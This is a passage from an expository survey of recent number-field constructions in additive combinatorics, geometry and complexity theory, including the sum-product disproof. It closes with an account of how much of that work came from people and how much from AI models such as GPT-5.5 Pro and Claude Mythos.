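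For N = 1,000, all values lie between 30 and 1,013,016, and about 405,000 whole numbers in this range leave one of the six remainders. Without the restriction on remainders, there could be up to 500,500 values, since exchanging x and y does not change f_Q.

More primes give a larger saving. An odd prime p has (p+1)/2 squares among its p remainders, counting 0, so the values of f_Q use at most a proportion

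ρ = the product of (p+1)/(2p) over all primes p dividing Q

of the remainders modulo Q. Each prime multiplies ρ by a little more than 1/2. But Q cannot be much larger than N, or the term Q(x+y) would spread the values over a range much longer than N². This leaves room for only about log N/log log N primes, the same limit that Erdős had met with unit distances.

For example, if N = 10^100, Q can be the product of the 52 primes from 3 to 241, which is about 10^98, and the number of values is at most about N^1.85. The exponent is about 1.95 for an N with a million digits and tends to 2 as N grows, so the whole numbers do not give a power saving.

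The idea of using squares in this way came from a method that Pohoata had developed with four colleagues. *A combinatorial large sieve for Sidon sets, distances, and norm forms* (Croot, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method, for example, to sets of m numbers chosen from 1², 2², …, N² in which no difference occurs twice. Let q be a product of odd primes that is at most N. The squares use only a proportion ρ of the remainders modulo q, so at least about m²/(ρq) pairs of elements have the same remainder, and their differences are multiples of q. Only about 2N²/q such multiples are small enough, and each can occur only once, so m is at most about √(2ρ)·N. In Pohoata's construction, the same shortage of remainders limits the number of values a polynomial takes.

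### Remainders in a number field

To get a power saving, Pohoata keeps Q fixed and lets the degree d of a number field grow. This works because a split prime gives d remainders rather than one.

The primes 3 and 5 both split in Q(√19). The algebraic integers in this field are the numbers a+b√19, where a and b are integers. Modulo 3, 19 equals 1, so we can replace √19 by 1 or −1. Modulo 5, 19 equals 4, so we can replace √19 by 2 or −2. Every algebraic integer in the field therefore has two remainders modulo 3 and two modulo 5, and all combinations of the four occur.

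If x and y are algebraic integers of this field, f_Q(x,y) is a square under each of the four replacements. For example, when x = 1+√19 and y = 0, f_Q is 35+17√19, and its remainders are 1 and 0 modulo 3, and 4 and 1 modulo 5. The values of f_Q lie in at most 2²×3² = 36 of the 3²×5² = 225 classes of algebraic integers modulo 15, so the proportion has fallen from 6/15 to (6/15)².

In a totally real field of degree d where 3 and 5 split, the proportion is at most (6/15)^d. For d = 10, that is about one class in 10,000.

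A prime that does not split is much less useful. In Q(√3), 5 stays prime, and 13 of the 25 classes modulo 5 are squares. That is 52 per cent, compared with (3/5)² = 36 per cent if 5 split. A prime that stays prime rules out only about half of the classes, however large the degree of the field.

### Beating the constant

A small proportion of classes is not enough by itself, because the values of f_Q might lie in a box that contains far more algebraic integers than there are pairs (x,y). Suppose that the root discriminant of the field is at most D. Pohoata takes the set P of all algebraic integers whose d values lie between −X and X, where X is a constant at least as large as Q. The values of f_Q on P are then limited in three steps:

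1. Under every embedding, f_Q(x,y) has size at most 2QX+4X², which is at most 6X².
2. Two different algebraic integers in the same class modulo Q differ by Q times a nonzero algebraic integer. They are therefore at least Q apart under some embedding. By the same packing argument as for all algebraic integers in a box, each class contains at most (12X²/Q+1)^d numbers within the bound 6X².
3. The values use at most (ρQ)^d classes, which gives at most (ρ(12X²+Q))^d values. Since Q is at most X², this is at most (13ρX²)^d.

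P has at least (X/√D)^d elements, so X^(2d) is at most D^d·|P|². The number of values of f_Q on P is therefore at most

(13Dρ)^d · |P|².

The factor 13 comes from the range of the values, and D from the spacing of the algebraic integers. The bound improves on the trivial |P|² only if 13Dρ is less than 1. Taking Q = 15 gives 13Dρ = 5.2D, which is far too large. Each additional split prime multiplies ρ by at most 2/3, and by nearly 1/2 if the prime is large, so enough primes will bring 13Dρ below 1, provided D does not grow too fast as we require more primes to split.

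Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had constructed towers for which D does not grow at all. The fields in these towers are totally real and have bounded root discriminant, and infinitely many primes split in every one of them. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna choose primes that already split in a large part of an infinite tower. Making such a prime split in the remaining fields affects the Golod–Shafarevich criterion so little that the tower stays infinite, and they can do this for infinitely many primes if these effects shrink fast enough.

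A later paper on distances, *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), uses a tower of this kind in which the degrees are powers of 2 and only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 may ramify. The root discriminants are then less than the product of these six primes, 255,255. With D = 255,255, 13D is about 3.3 million, less than 2^22, so 22 sufficiently large split primes are enough.

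Once the primes are chosen, Q and X stay fixed while d goes to infinity. Since P has at most (2X+1)^d elements, the factor (13Dρ)^d is at most |P|^(−c), where

c = log(1/(13Dρ))/log(2X+1).

Finally, one embedding maps P to a set of real numbers, and dividing every element by Q gives A. The identity for fractions above also holds for algebraic integers, so f takes at most |A|^(2−c) values on A. The polynomial f does not depend on the primes used to construct A.

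### Split primes instead of units

Pohoata's set is simpler than the one that disproves the sum-product conjecture. Apart from the division by Q, it is a box of algebraic integers, not multiplied by a set of units. Sums of two elements of P lie in a box twice as wide, so A has at most |A|^(1+ε) sums if X is large enough. The exponent c shrinks as X grows but stays positive for each ε. By Solymosi's inequality, a set with so few sums has at least |A|^(2−2ε−o(1)) products. So as ε gets smaller, the exponent for the number of products approaches its maximum of 2, while f still has a power saving.

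For sums and products, Bloom and colleagues could drop the split primes because products of units often coincide. That does not help with f, at least not in the same way. If x = gp and y = hq, where g and h are units and p and q lie in a box, then factoring g² out of (x−y)² leaves (p−(h/g)·q)². A larger X does not absorb the factor h/g. The same problem arises with A(A+A), which Roche-Newton and colleagues could not treat.

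All the saving for f therefore comes from remainders. Martinet's 1978 towers were enough for the sum-product disproof. However, their bounded root discriminant does not guarantee that a chosen prime splits, so Pohoata needed the newer towers.

### Other polynomials

Pohoata's paper treats one polynomial, but the argument uses few of its properties. For x+(x+2y)², which is also neither additive nor multiplicative, the values on P have size at most 10X² after the same rescaling. The constant 13 becomes 21, and a few more primes may be needed. But the quadratic part has to be a multiple of a square. The polynomial x²+xy+y² takes every remainder modulo every prime except 3, so there are almost no missing remainders for the argument to exploit. No counterexample to Elekes's conjecture has appeared for this polynomial.

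In higher degree, the count fails for another reason. A cubic polynomial can take values of size about X³ on P, and a box of that size contains many more algebraic integers than there are pairs in P. Restricting to cubes or other special remainders does not reduce that number enough.

Units become useful again with more than two variables. In *Power-Saving Bounds For Monic Minkowski Polynomials*, Lavine (2026) replaces each power of x in a one-variable polynomial with a product set. For example, x²+x becomes AA+A, and x³+2x becomes AAA+A+A, where each copy of A can contribute a different element. If the polynomial has leading coefficient 1 and degree k ≥ 2, there are arbitrarily large sets A for which the resulting set has at most |A|^(k−c) elements, where c > 0 depends on the polynomial. The proof takes the units out of the longest product, as Roche-Newton and colleagues did for AA+A, and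 chooses X large enough for the shorter products to fit into the same box.

The leading coefficient matters because two products of the same length can contain different units, which creates the same obstacle as for f. For some leading coefficients, no power saving is possible. Balog and Roche-Newton had proved that AA+AA+AA+AA has at least |A|² elements for every finite set A of positive numbers. For AA+AA, the answer is unknown. Alex Iosevich, Roche-Newton and Rudnev claimed a lower bound of |A|^(2−o(1)) but later retracted the claim, though they still believed the bound.

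Garaev and Konyagin (2026), in *On polynomial expanders with many variables*, found polynomials for which a full power of |A| is guaranteed. Their simplest interesting example is

x₁x₃ + (x₂−x₁)x₄,

which takes at least a constant times |A|² values when all four variables run through any finite set A of complex numbers. More generally, for every n ≥ 2 they give a polynomial in n+2 variables that takes at least a constant times |A|^n values.

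## Results in geometry and computer science built on the same number fields

### Copies of any pattern

The unit distance problem is the simplest case of the problem of finding how many congruent copies of a finite pattern S, such as the corners of a triangle, n points in the plane can contain. Copies may be turned or reflected but must keep their size. Two points of a copy determine the rest up to reflection, so the upper bound for unit distances, a constant times n^(4/3), applies to every pattern.

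In 2005 Peter Brass and János Pach asked whether every finite pattern can have n^(1+c/log log n) congruent copies among n points in the plane, as Erdős had shown for pairs of points. The answer was known to be yes for triangles and for patterns cut from a square or triangular lattice, but Brass and Pach thought it was probably no for most others. In June 2026, Bhattacharya and Goenka proved in *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* that the answer is always yes, and that even more copies are possible. Every pattern of two or more points can have at least a constant times n^(1+δ) copies for infinitely many n, where δ > 0 depends on the pattern.

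The argument starts from Sawin's refinement of the unit distance construction, which supplies many complex numbers w of absolute value 1 such that x+w is in the point set for many points x. Multiplying a pattern S by w rotates it without changing its size, so the points x+wz, with z running through S, form a copy of S. If the points z are algebraic integers in one of the fields of the tower, many of these copies stay inside the set. As with unit distances, there are enough rotations to outweigh the loss of the copies that don't. An equilateral triangle is a pattern of this kind, and its exponent is 1.014, the same as for a pair of points.

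No number field contains π, so the pattern {0, 1, π} needs a new idea. Bhattacharya and Goenka treat π as a second coordinate, taking all points x+πy with x and y in the old set. A copy of the pattern consists of x+πy, (x+w)+πy and x+π(y+w). Different pairs (x, y) give different points, since otherwise π would be a quotient of two numbers in the field. Other patterns may need more such coordinates. Each added coordinate enlarges the set without adding rotations, which lowers the exponent. For {0, 1, π}, the exponent is 1.007.

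Pach had conjectured that some triangle has far fewer copies than the equilateral one, and triangles like {0, 1, π} are plausible candidates. But Bhattacharya and Goenka expect a refined construction to make δ depend only on the number of points in the pattern. They declare no use of AI.

### Distances that survive deletion

A set with many unit distances can have large parts with none. In July, *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, by Sungchul Lee, Pohoata and Daniel Zhu, gave sets in which every large part repeats some distance often. For some δ > 0 and every n, there is a set P of n points in the plane such that every subset A with at least two points has a distance shared by at least a constant times

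|A|²/n^(1−δ)

ordered pairs. Even if only n^(1−δ/2) points survive, some distance still occurs about n^(δ/2) times per surviving point. The repeated distance may depend on which points survive.

Croot and colleagues had proved a similar result for the ordinary square grid, but with a gain smaller than any power of n. A gain of a power of n matters for two problems of Erdős, about how many points one can always choose from n points in the plane without forming an isosceles triangle, or without repeating a distance. For points on a line, the answers are n^(1−o(1)) and about √n, if three equally spaced points count as an isosceles triangle. In P, every subset of n^(1−δ) points contains an isosceles triangle, as Erdős conjectured in 1980, and every subset of n^(1/2−δ) points repeats a distance. David Conlon, Jacob Fox and four colleagues had asked whether one can always find n^(1/2−o(1)) points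 without a repeated distance, and P shows that one cannot.

The square grid and the prime 5 illustrate the proof. Sorting the points (x, y) of A by the remainder of x+2y modulo 5 gives five classes. Whichever points A contains, at least about a fifth of all pairs have both points in the same class. If the coordinates of such a pair differ by u and v, then u = −2v modulo 5, so the squared distance u²+v² is 5v² = 0 modulo 5. Sorting by x−2y gives another fifth of the pairs, with some overlap. Up to two fifths of the squared distances are therefore multiples of 5, compared with one fifth of whole numbers, and this concentration on fewer values forces more distances to repeat.

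In a field of degree d where 5 splits, there are two ways of sorting for each of the d prime ideals, which gives 2^d combinations. With k split primes there are 2^(kd) combinations, which outweigh the losses from the discriminant if k is large enough. This proof does not use ideal classes, because any repeated distance works. The proof by OpenAI's model needed them to find elements of size exactly 1.

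The joint paper grew out of an earlier manuscript by Lee, who had used ChatGPT to find a set of n points in which every subset of n^(1/2−δ) points contains a repeated distance. Pohoata and four colleagues had already remarked that such a result should follow from their methods. The joint paper's new result is that a single set has all these properties.

### Two players, a line and a point

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each holds half of the input. Suppose Alice receives a line y = ax+b from a list of 2^n lines, and Bob receives a point (x, y) from a list of 2^n points. Both know the two lists, but neither sees what the other received. They want to decide whether Bob's point lies on Alice's line using as few bits as possible, with no limit on how much they calculate. Alice can always send the position of her line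 in the list, which takes n bits, and Bob can reply with the answer.

Coin flips that both players can see greatly reduce the communication needed for some tasks. The classic example is deciding whether two strings of n bits are equal, which takes n+1 bits without randomness. With shared coin flips, the players can choose a random set of positions, and Alice tells Bob whether her string has an even or odd number of 1s there. If the strings differ, this reveals the difference with probability 1/2. Two rounds miss it with probability 1/4, however long the strings are, which is within the usual error limit of 1/3.

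Most known tasks with a constant randomised cost are built out of equality. Computer scientists make this precise by giving the players an equality oracle instead of coin flips. In each query, which costs 1, Alice and Bob each submit a string and both learn whether the strings are the same. The players can replace any query with a few random bits, so tasks that need few queries also have a low randomised cost. In 2025, Mika Göös, Nathaniel Harms and Artur Riazanov showed that the converse is false, with a task that has constant randomised cost but needs at least about √n queries.

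In June, Goh and Hatami found the largest possible gap (*Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals*, 2026). For their lists of lines and points, a constant number of random bits is enough, but the number of queries grows in proportion to n. The gap can't be wider because Alice can communicate her line with n queries, one for each bit.

#### A random embedding instead of a random prime

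Lists of whole numbers almost work. Let a and x run from −√m to √m, and b and y from −m to m. To test whether z = ax+b−y is 0, Alice and Bob can pick a random prime p and compare remainders modulo p. But for any fixed set of primes, a nonzero z may be divisible by all of them, so Alice and Bob have to choose p from a range that grows with n, and sending the remainders takes about log n bits. Göös, Harms, Florian Richter and Anastasia Sofronova proved in April 2026 that no other method does better for these lists.

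Goh and Hatami replaced the random prime by a random embedding. They take a totally real field of degree d and a constant C. The numbers a and x run through the algebraic integers whose values under every embedding have size at most √C, and b and y through those whose values have size at most C. Then the players proceed as follows:

1. Coin flips choose one of the d embeddings, σᵢ.
2. Alice sends Bob σᵢ(a) and σᵢ(b), rounded to a fixed accuracy. Neither is larger than C in size, so this takes a constant number of bits.
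3. Bob works out σᵢ(z) approximately and checks whether it could be 0.

If the point lies on the line, z is 0 under every embedding. If it doesn't, z can still be so close to 0 under some embeddings that Bob might mistake it for 0. For example, 7−4√3 is about 0.07 under one embedding of Q(√3).

The norm limits how often this can happen. Since z is a nonzero algebraic integer, its d values have an average size of at least 1, and none is larger than 3C. If fewer than one in 6C of the values had size above 1/2, the average would be below 3C/(6C) + 1/2 = 1. A random embedding therefore reveals that z is nonzero with probability at least 1/(6C), and after 7C rounds the probability of missing it is below 1/3. The number of rounds does not depend on d, so the resources needed stay constant as the lists grow.

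#### Why equality queries do not help

The lower bound on queries comes from a table with a row for each line and a column for each point. An entry is 1 if the point lies on the line and 0 otherwise. We can assign a vector to each row and each column so that every entry is the inner product of its row's vector and its column's vector. The factorisation norm of the table is the smallest possible product, over all such assignments, of the lengths of the longest row vector and the longest column vector. If q queries are enough for the task, this norm is at most 4^q.

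Two lines meet in at most one point, so no two rows have 1s in the same two columns. A theorem of Igor Balla, Lianna Hambardzumyan and István Tomon implies that the norm of such a table is at least a constant times the square root of the average number of 1s per row. Goh and Hatami therefore needed only N lines and N points with at least N^(1+c) incidences, for some fixed c > 0.

Their boxes provide these. If the values of a and x have size at most √(C/2), and those of b at most C/2, then the values of y = ax+b have size at most C, so the point (x, y) is on Bob's list. Up to factors exponential in d but independent of C, there are C^(2d) such choices of a, x and b, and N is C^(3d/2). This requires the bounded root discriminant, without which boxes of a fixed size might be almost empty. A large C makes the extra factors negligible and gives N^(4/3−ε) incidences, nearly the maximum that the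 Szemerédi–Trotter theorem allows. The norm is then at least about N^(1/6−ε). Since N = 2^n, Alice and Bob need about n/12 queries.

The result also gives a stronger negative answer to a question about geometric tasks. Harms and Viktor Zamaraev had asked whether constant sign rank and constant randomised complexity together imply that a constant number of queries is enough. A task has constant sign rank if some matrix of bounded rank is negative where the task's table has a 1 and positive where it has a 0. For point–line tables, the matrix with entries (ax+b−y)²−t works when t > 0 is small enough. A counterexample from 2025 needed about log n queries, and the new one needs a fixed fraction of n. Goh and Hatami declare no use of AI.

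### Colouring points evenly

The factorisation norm also measures how evenly one can colour a set of points red and blue. The discrepancy of the set is the largest difference between the numbers of red and blue points on any line, under the colouring that makes this difference smallest. Bernard Chazelle and Alexey Lvov had shown that the discrepancy of n points can be about n^(1/6) and no larger, apart from logarithmic factors. Goh and Hatami's norm has the same exponent because, again apart from logarithmic factors, it equals the largest discrepancy of any subset of the points.

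In *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (August 2026), Adibelli and Tomon studied the same problem for hyperplanes in d dimensions. They constructed sets with discrepancy at least about n^(1/2−1/(d+1)), which they believe is the right order. They also lowered the known upper bound, n^(1/2−1/(2d)), by a small power of n. In three dimensions, the exponent now lies between 1/4 and 2/7; the earlier upper bound was 1/3. The sets with large discrepancy come from grids of whole numbers, and none of these results uses number fields.

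The paper uses number fields only in its last part, which returns to Alice and Bob. Adibelli and Tomon replace lines with hyperplanes in d dimensions and get tables with constant randomised communication complexity and a norm of at least N^(1/2−2/d−ε). For large d this is almost the maximum, since no N by N table of 0s and 1s has a norm above √N. The result raises the required number of queries from about n/12 to about n/4.

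In three or more dimensions, two hyperplanes can share many points, so counting incidences is no longer enough to bound the norm. Adibelli and Tomon compare the table with a matrix of complex numbers of absolute value 1, built from the algebraic integers modulo a whole number q. The matrix entry is 1 wherever the point lies on the hyperplane, so every incidence adds to the overlap between the matrix and the table. They also need only one random embedding, whereas Goh and Hatami's method repeats the test, because with slightly finer rounding at most a third of the embeddings can make a nonzero number look like 0.

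According to their declaration, ChatGPT played a significant role in extending the upper bound from hyperplanes to curved surfaces and in proving the lemma behind the complex matrix.

### Finding the furthest pair

Saha, Xu and Ye (2026) also used split primes to settle a question about running times. Finding the two points furthest apart among n points in d dimensions takes about n² steps if one compares all pairs. The best algorithms take about n^(2−c/d) steps, so their advantage disappears as d grows. *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* proved in June that this loss of advantage is unavoidable if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This widely used assumption is, roughly, that no algorithm for logical satisfiability is much faster than trying every assignment. If it holds, n^(2−o(1)) steps are necessary whenever the dimension tends to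 infinity, however slowly, provided the dimension is easy to compute. An earlier theorem by Chen covered dimensions that grow extremely slowly, but not arbitrarily slowly.

The proof starts from the problem of finding two vectors of 0s and 1s that have no 1 in the same place. This problem is already hard under the same assumption. The vectors' length is proportional to log n, so they have to be compressed into far fewer coordinates. Chen had packed b bits into one whole number by choosing its remainders modulo b different primes. For example, 85 encodes the bits 1, 0, 1 because these are its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying two such numbers multiplies their corresponding bits.

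But the product of b different primes is at least about b^b, and numbers that large make the reduction too slow. Erdős ran into the same shortage of small primes in the unit distance problem. In a number field whose degree is proportional to b, a fixed number of split primes supply enough prime ideals for all b bits, and the numbers grow only exponentially in b.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the first version of this proof after Saha and colleagues asked it to apply OpenAI's unit distance proof to Chen's bound. They say this prompt was essentially their only meaningful mathematical input. The proof took several rounds of further attempts and corrections. They then used Aristotle, another AI system, to verify the main lemma in Lean, assuming three standard results from number theory.

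### Waves that concentrate too much

*Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (Cairo, Fenves and colleagues, November 2026) disproved the local Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture in Fourier analysis. It is the most far-reaching of the later papers that cite the sum-product disproof. The conjecture concerns waves whose frequencies all lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere. If a region in a ball of radius R contains no more than length 1 of any straight line, the conjecture implies that such a wave's energy in the region is at most a constant times R^ε times the total energy of its frequencies, for every ε > 0.

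Hannah Cairo had disproved the version without the factor R^ε in 2025. Later examples showed a loss of a full power of R, but only for specially constructed random surfaces, so the conjecture could still have been true for the sphere and the paraboloid. Cairo and colleagues proved that it fails for both, and for every sufficiently smooth surface that is curved at some point. For surfaces with three continuous derivatives, the factor must be at least about R^0.00001.

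Cairo and colleagues turn a constant factor into a power, as Bloom's blog post describes. Cairo's 2025 example gives finite configurations on a parabola that exceed the conjectured bound by any chosen constant factor. Lists of k points from such a configuration exceed the bound by a factor exponential in k, but they lie in a space whose dimension grows with k. A totally real field of degree k brings them back to the plane and preserves the necessary equations. Because the original points are not algebraic integers, Cairo and colleagues enlarge the configuration and replace each point with a box big enough to contain many algebraic integers but small enough to keep the boxes apart.

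The result rules out one approach to the restriction conjecture, a central problem about waves of this kind. Elias Stein had raised the possibility of a stronger inequality that would have linked it to the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets containing a needle in every direction. That inequality implies the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, so it is also false for the sphere and the paraboloid. OpenAI proved restriction estimates for both surfaces in October by a different method.

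ChatGPT generated an early proof of a special case in August and September, when the mathematicians asked it to improve bounds from one of their own papers. They then found a more direct, more general argument themselves. In separate experiments without strong hints towards that paper, ChatGPT did not find a proof.

### The minimal distance problem

Number fields of high degree can also help without bounded root discriminants. One example is the problem of placing n points in a square of side 1, and drawing a line through each, so that every point is as far as possible from the lines through the others. Equally spaced points with parallel lines give a distance of 1/n. Alex Cohen, Pohoata and Dmitrii Zakharov had shown that no arrangement does better than n^(−2/3+o(1)), while the best known construction reached about n^(−0.811). In July, Pohoata (2026), in *The sharp exponent for the minimal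 distance problem*, reached n^(−2/3−ε) for every ε > 0, which settles the exponent at −2/3.

The construction assigns to each pair of numbers a and y the point ((a+y²)/2, y) and the line through it in the direction (y, 1). At the assigned point, the quantity 2X−Y² equals a, where X and Y are the point's coordinates. Moving along the line by t times (y, 1) changes this value to a−t². If the line also passes through the point for another pair a′ and y′, then a−a′ = (y′−y)². Therefore, if the values of a come from a set in which no two different elements differ by a square, each line passes through only its own assigned point.

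The largest known sets of whole numbers from 1 to N in which no two elements differ by a nonzero square have about N^0.733 elements. The algebraic integers with trace 0 in a totally real field of degree d give a much better construction. The trace of an element is the sum of its d values. The difference of two elements of trace 0 also has trace 0, so it cannot be a nonzero square, which has positive trace because its values are squares of nonzero real numbers. In Q(√3), for example, the algebraic integers of trace 0 are the multiples b√3, and the square of p+q√3 has trace 2p²+6q².

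Requiring trace 0 removes only one of the d dimensions. Norms then keep each point at least about n^(−2d/(3d−2)) away from the other lines. The exponent is −0.8 for d = 4, already better than the previous record, and −0.671 for d = 100.

Pohoata fixes the field first and then lets the boxes of algebraic integers grow, so any constant that depends on the field, including its discriminant, becomes negligible compared with a power of n. The fields generated by 2cos(2π/p) therefore work, although their root discriminants grow too fast for the sum-product construction. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* shows that this construction fails in any fixed field. For minimal distances, every fixed field gives a power of n, and a higher degree only brings the exponent closer to −2/3.

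Pohoata had hoped to reach the exponent −4/5 by adapting the known sets of whole numbers to number fields. The idea of using trace 0 instead, which led to −2/3, came from GPT-5.6 Pro.

The same points and lines, taken modulo q for many primes q, give nearly q^(3/2) points in the plane over F_q, each on a line that contains none of the others. Pohoata and three colleagues had conjectured in January that for all large primes the number of such points is smaller than q^(3/2) by a fixed power of q.

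The new exponent also limits what the minimal distance problem can contribute to Heilbronn's triangle problem, which asks how large the smallest triangle formed by n points in the unit square can be. The best upper bound, n^(−7/6+o(1)), comes from pairing points that are about n^(−1/2) apart and drawing a line through each pair. Some other point must then lie within about n^(−2/3) of one of these lines. Pohoata conjectures that a better bound exists, but proving one would require using more of the geometry of the triangles, because the n^(−2/3) distance cannot be improved in general.

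## How much of the disproof was human, and whether AI could have found it alone

Bloom and colleagues write in their preprint that OpenAI's unit distance proof inspired them to revisit whether number fields of large degree could disprove the sum-product conjecture. In the early stages they used GPT-5.5 Pro, a publicly available OpenAI model, as a sounding board. They describe the final proof, including all the main ideas, as almost entirely human. The one exception is Lemma 3.4, which GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. They wrote everything in the paper themselves.

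Lemma 3.4, the golden-ratio lemma, keeps different units of a totally real field apart. A theorem of Schinzel already gave the mathematicians what they needed. It implies that, for every unit except 1 and −1, the logarithms of the values have an average size of at least log φ ≈ 0.48. The lemma only guarantees that one of them is that large, but this is enough for the disproof, and its proof takes a few lines. The sketch at the start of the preprint still relies on Schinzel's theorem, so the disproof would stand without the model's suggestion. Akshat Mudgal, a human mathematician, arguably added more by suggesting that the construction be applied to linear equations in multiplicative groups, which led to a separate theorem.

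AI contributed more through the unit distance proof itself. Most of the ingredients of the sum-product disproof already existed. Balog and Wooley's sets and Martinet's fields had been available for more than a decade, and Zhelezov and Pálvölgyi had drawn attention to units in fields of very large degree in 2020. OpenAI's proof showed that fields of this kind could beat a bound conjectured by Erdős by a fixed power of the number of points, which gave the four mathematicians a reason to try them on sums and products.

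### Claude Mythos and a guided transcript

Two AI proofs of the same theorem soon became public. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that an agent built on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found one autonomously. That proof, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) sum–product bound over R*, again multiplies a box of units by a set of algebraic integers, but it uses another method to ensure that distinct pairs give distinct products.

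Suppose the logarithms of the units lie between −Y and Y, and choose a whole number m slightly larger than e^(2Y)+1. The second factor now consists of algebraic integers of the form 1+my, where y is an algebraic integer from a box. If ux = u′x′ for two units and two such numbers, then w = u/u′ is a unit that leaves remainder 1 modulo m, so w−1 is a multiple of m. If w−1 were not 0, its norm would have size at least m^d. But each of its values has size at most e^(2Y)+1, which is less than m. So w = 1, and the two pairs are the same.

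This argument is as short as the golden ratio one, but it weakens the result. The numbers 1+my are about m times as large as the numbers y, so the box containing the sums grows by an extra factor of e^(2Y) per dimension. To make up for this, the logarithm of |A| has to be about 3Y per dimension instead of Y, which cuts the saving in the exponent to about a third.

How much work the Mythos agent needed is unknown. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic's earlier work on the unit distance problem used many copies of its programming agent, Claude Code, which developed approaches in isolation. One copy then summarised these approaches for further copies. If the sum-product agent worked similarly, the one announced proof could have taken a great many attempts.

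The other proof is in a GPT-5.5 Pro transcript that Sébastien Bubeck published. Boris Alexeev wrote the prompts, one of which supplied the unit distance proof and told the model to disprove the sum-product conjecture with the same approach. The transcript shows that a public model could carry out the plan once someone had proposed it. Bloom and colleagues also started from the unit distance proof, but nobody had told them that its approach would work for sums and products.

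### Eight runs without the unit distance proof

In July, Huang (2026) ran a cleaner test, reported in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over R with GPT-5.5 Pro*, using the version of the model dated 23 April 2026 with web search and all other tools switched off. That version predates OpenAI's unit distance proof, and it predates the human disproof by about five weeks, so neither could have been in its training data. The model therefore had no example to follow, unlike the four mathematicians and the model in Alexeev's transcript.

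It did get some help from the instructions. The system prompt, which sets the task for the whole conversation, described the theorem as recently proved and accepted by mathematicians, and asked for an independent proof. Each trial then had three rounds:

1. The first prompt stated that there are a constant c > 0 and infinitely many finite sets of real numbers with at most |A|^(2−c) sums and products, and remarked that this disproves the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. It asked for the most promising approach, a step-by-step plan, and a precise statement of every remaining gap.
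2. The second prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof, and allowed the model to change its approach.
3. The third prompt asked the model to look for errors and gaps in its own proof, repair them, and write out the final version in full.

Apart from the theorem and the remark, the three prompts contain nothing specific to the problem. They do not mention number fields or units.

Seven of the eight trials produced a correct proof. The table gives the number of reasoning tokens in thousands. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text the model generates before it writes its answer.

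| Trial | Plan | Proof | Review | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 162.0 | Proof with units |
| 2 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 182.2 | Incomplete |
| 3 | 51.1 | 31.8 | 16.1 | 99.0 | Proof with units |
| 4 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 16.5 | 148.5 | Proof without units |
| 5 | 68.3 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 111.1 | Proof with units |
| 6 | 62.8 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 109.7 | Proof with units |
| 7 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 131.8 | Proof without units |
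| 8 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 115.0 | Proof with units |

The model used a mean of 132,400 tokens per trial, or 151,300 per correct proof if the failed trial is included. That is roughly the length of one long book. In trials 1 and 2, the first plan went in the wrong direction. The model corrected this in the second round of trial 1 but never did in trial 2, where it used more than three times as many tokens on the review as in a typical successful trial. It then identified the gap in its argument instead of presenting the proof as finished.

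Huang checked all seven proofs, using GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro to help understand them, and published the code and all the model's answers. Eight trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 47 to over 99 per cent), but they rule out a lucky accident.

### Ten proofs compared

Huang compared the seven proofs with the human one, the Mythos one and the one in Alexeev's transcript. All ten use totally real fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant. Eight of them, including the three earlier ones, multiply units by other algebraic integers. They differ mainly in how they handle the possibility that different pairs give the same product. The proof from trial 5 handles this essentially as Bloom and colleagues do. The proof from trial 6 avoids the issue by using only the fact that A has at least as many elements as the second factor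 P, and bounding the number of products another way.

Huang finds the proof from trial 8 particularly elegant. It adds a whole number q to every element of P. If two different pairs collide, then

u(q+p) = u′(q+p′), and so (u−u′)·q = u′p′−up.

If u and u′ are equal, then so are p and p′. If u and u′ differ, the equation holds for only one value of q. There are finitely many choices of u, u′, p and p′, so only finitely many values of q can cause a collision, and q can be any other whole number.

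The number q may have to be enormous, but the bound on the number of sums doesn't depend on its size. Each sum is (u+u′)·q plus an element up+u′p′ of the same box as before. The first part takes at most |U|² values, where U is the set of units, and |A|² is |U|²·|P|². So the number of sums is far smaller than |A|² if the box contains far fewer than |P|² algebraic integers, which is true if P is large enough.

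### Proofs without units

In trials 4 and 7, the model found a construction that differs from all the public proofs. Choose a small number p between 0 and 1 and a large number T. The set A consists of all algebraic integers whose values y₁, …, y_d under the d embeddings satisfy

|y₁|^p + … + |y_d|^p ≤ d·T^p.

In two dimensions, this region looks like a star with four long points along the axes. A value can be very large if the others are small enough. For example, if d = 2, p = 1/2 and T = 25, the square roots of the two sizes must add up to at most 10. The points (49, 9) and (81, 1) both satisfy this, since 7 + 3 = 10 and 9 + 1 = 10.

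When p is at most 1, |x+y|^p is never more than |x|^p+|y|^p. For a sum of two elements of A, the left side of the condition is therefore at most 2d·T^p. This equals d·(2^(1/p)·T)^p, so the sum satisfies the original condition with T replaced by 2^(1/p)·T.

For products, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|x₁y₁|^(p/2) + … + |x_dy_d|^(p/2) ≤ √(|x₁|^p+…+|x_d|^p) · √(|y₁|^p+…+|y_d|^p) ≤ d·T^p.

Since T^p = (T²)^(p/2), the product satisfies the condition with p replaced by p/2 and T by T². In the example, the sum is (130, 10), whose square roots add up to about 14.6, within the new limit of 20. The product is (3969, 9), whose fourth roots add up to about 9.7, within the limit of 10.

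It remains to show that the regions for sums and products contain far fewer than |A|² algebraic integers. Comparing volumes shows why p has to be small. For small p and large d, the region that defines A has a volume of about (2T·√(2π/p))^d. The number of algebraic integers in it is the same up to a factor of the form C^d, where C depends on the root discriminant but not on p or T. Ignoring such factors, we get

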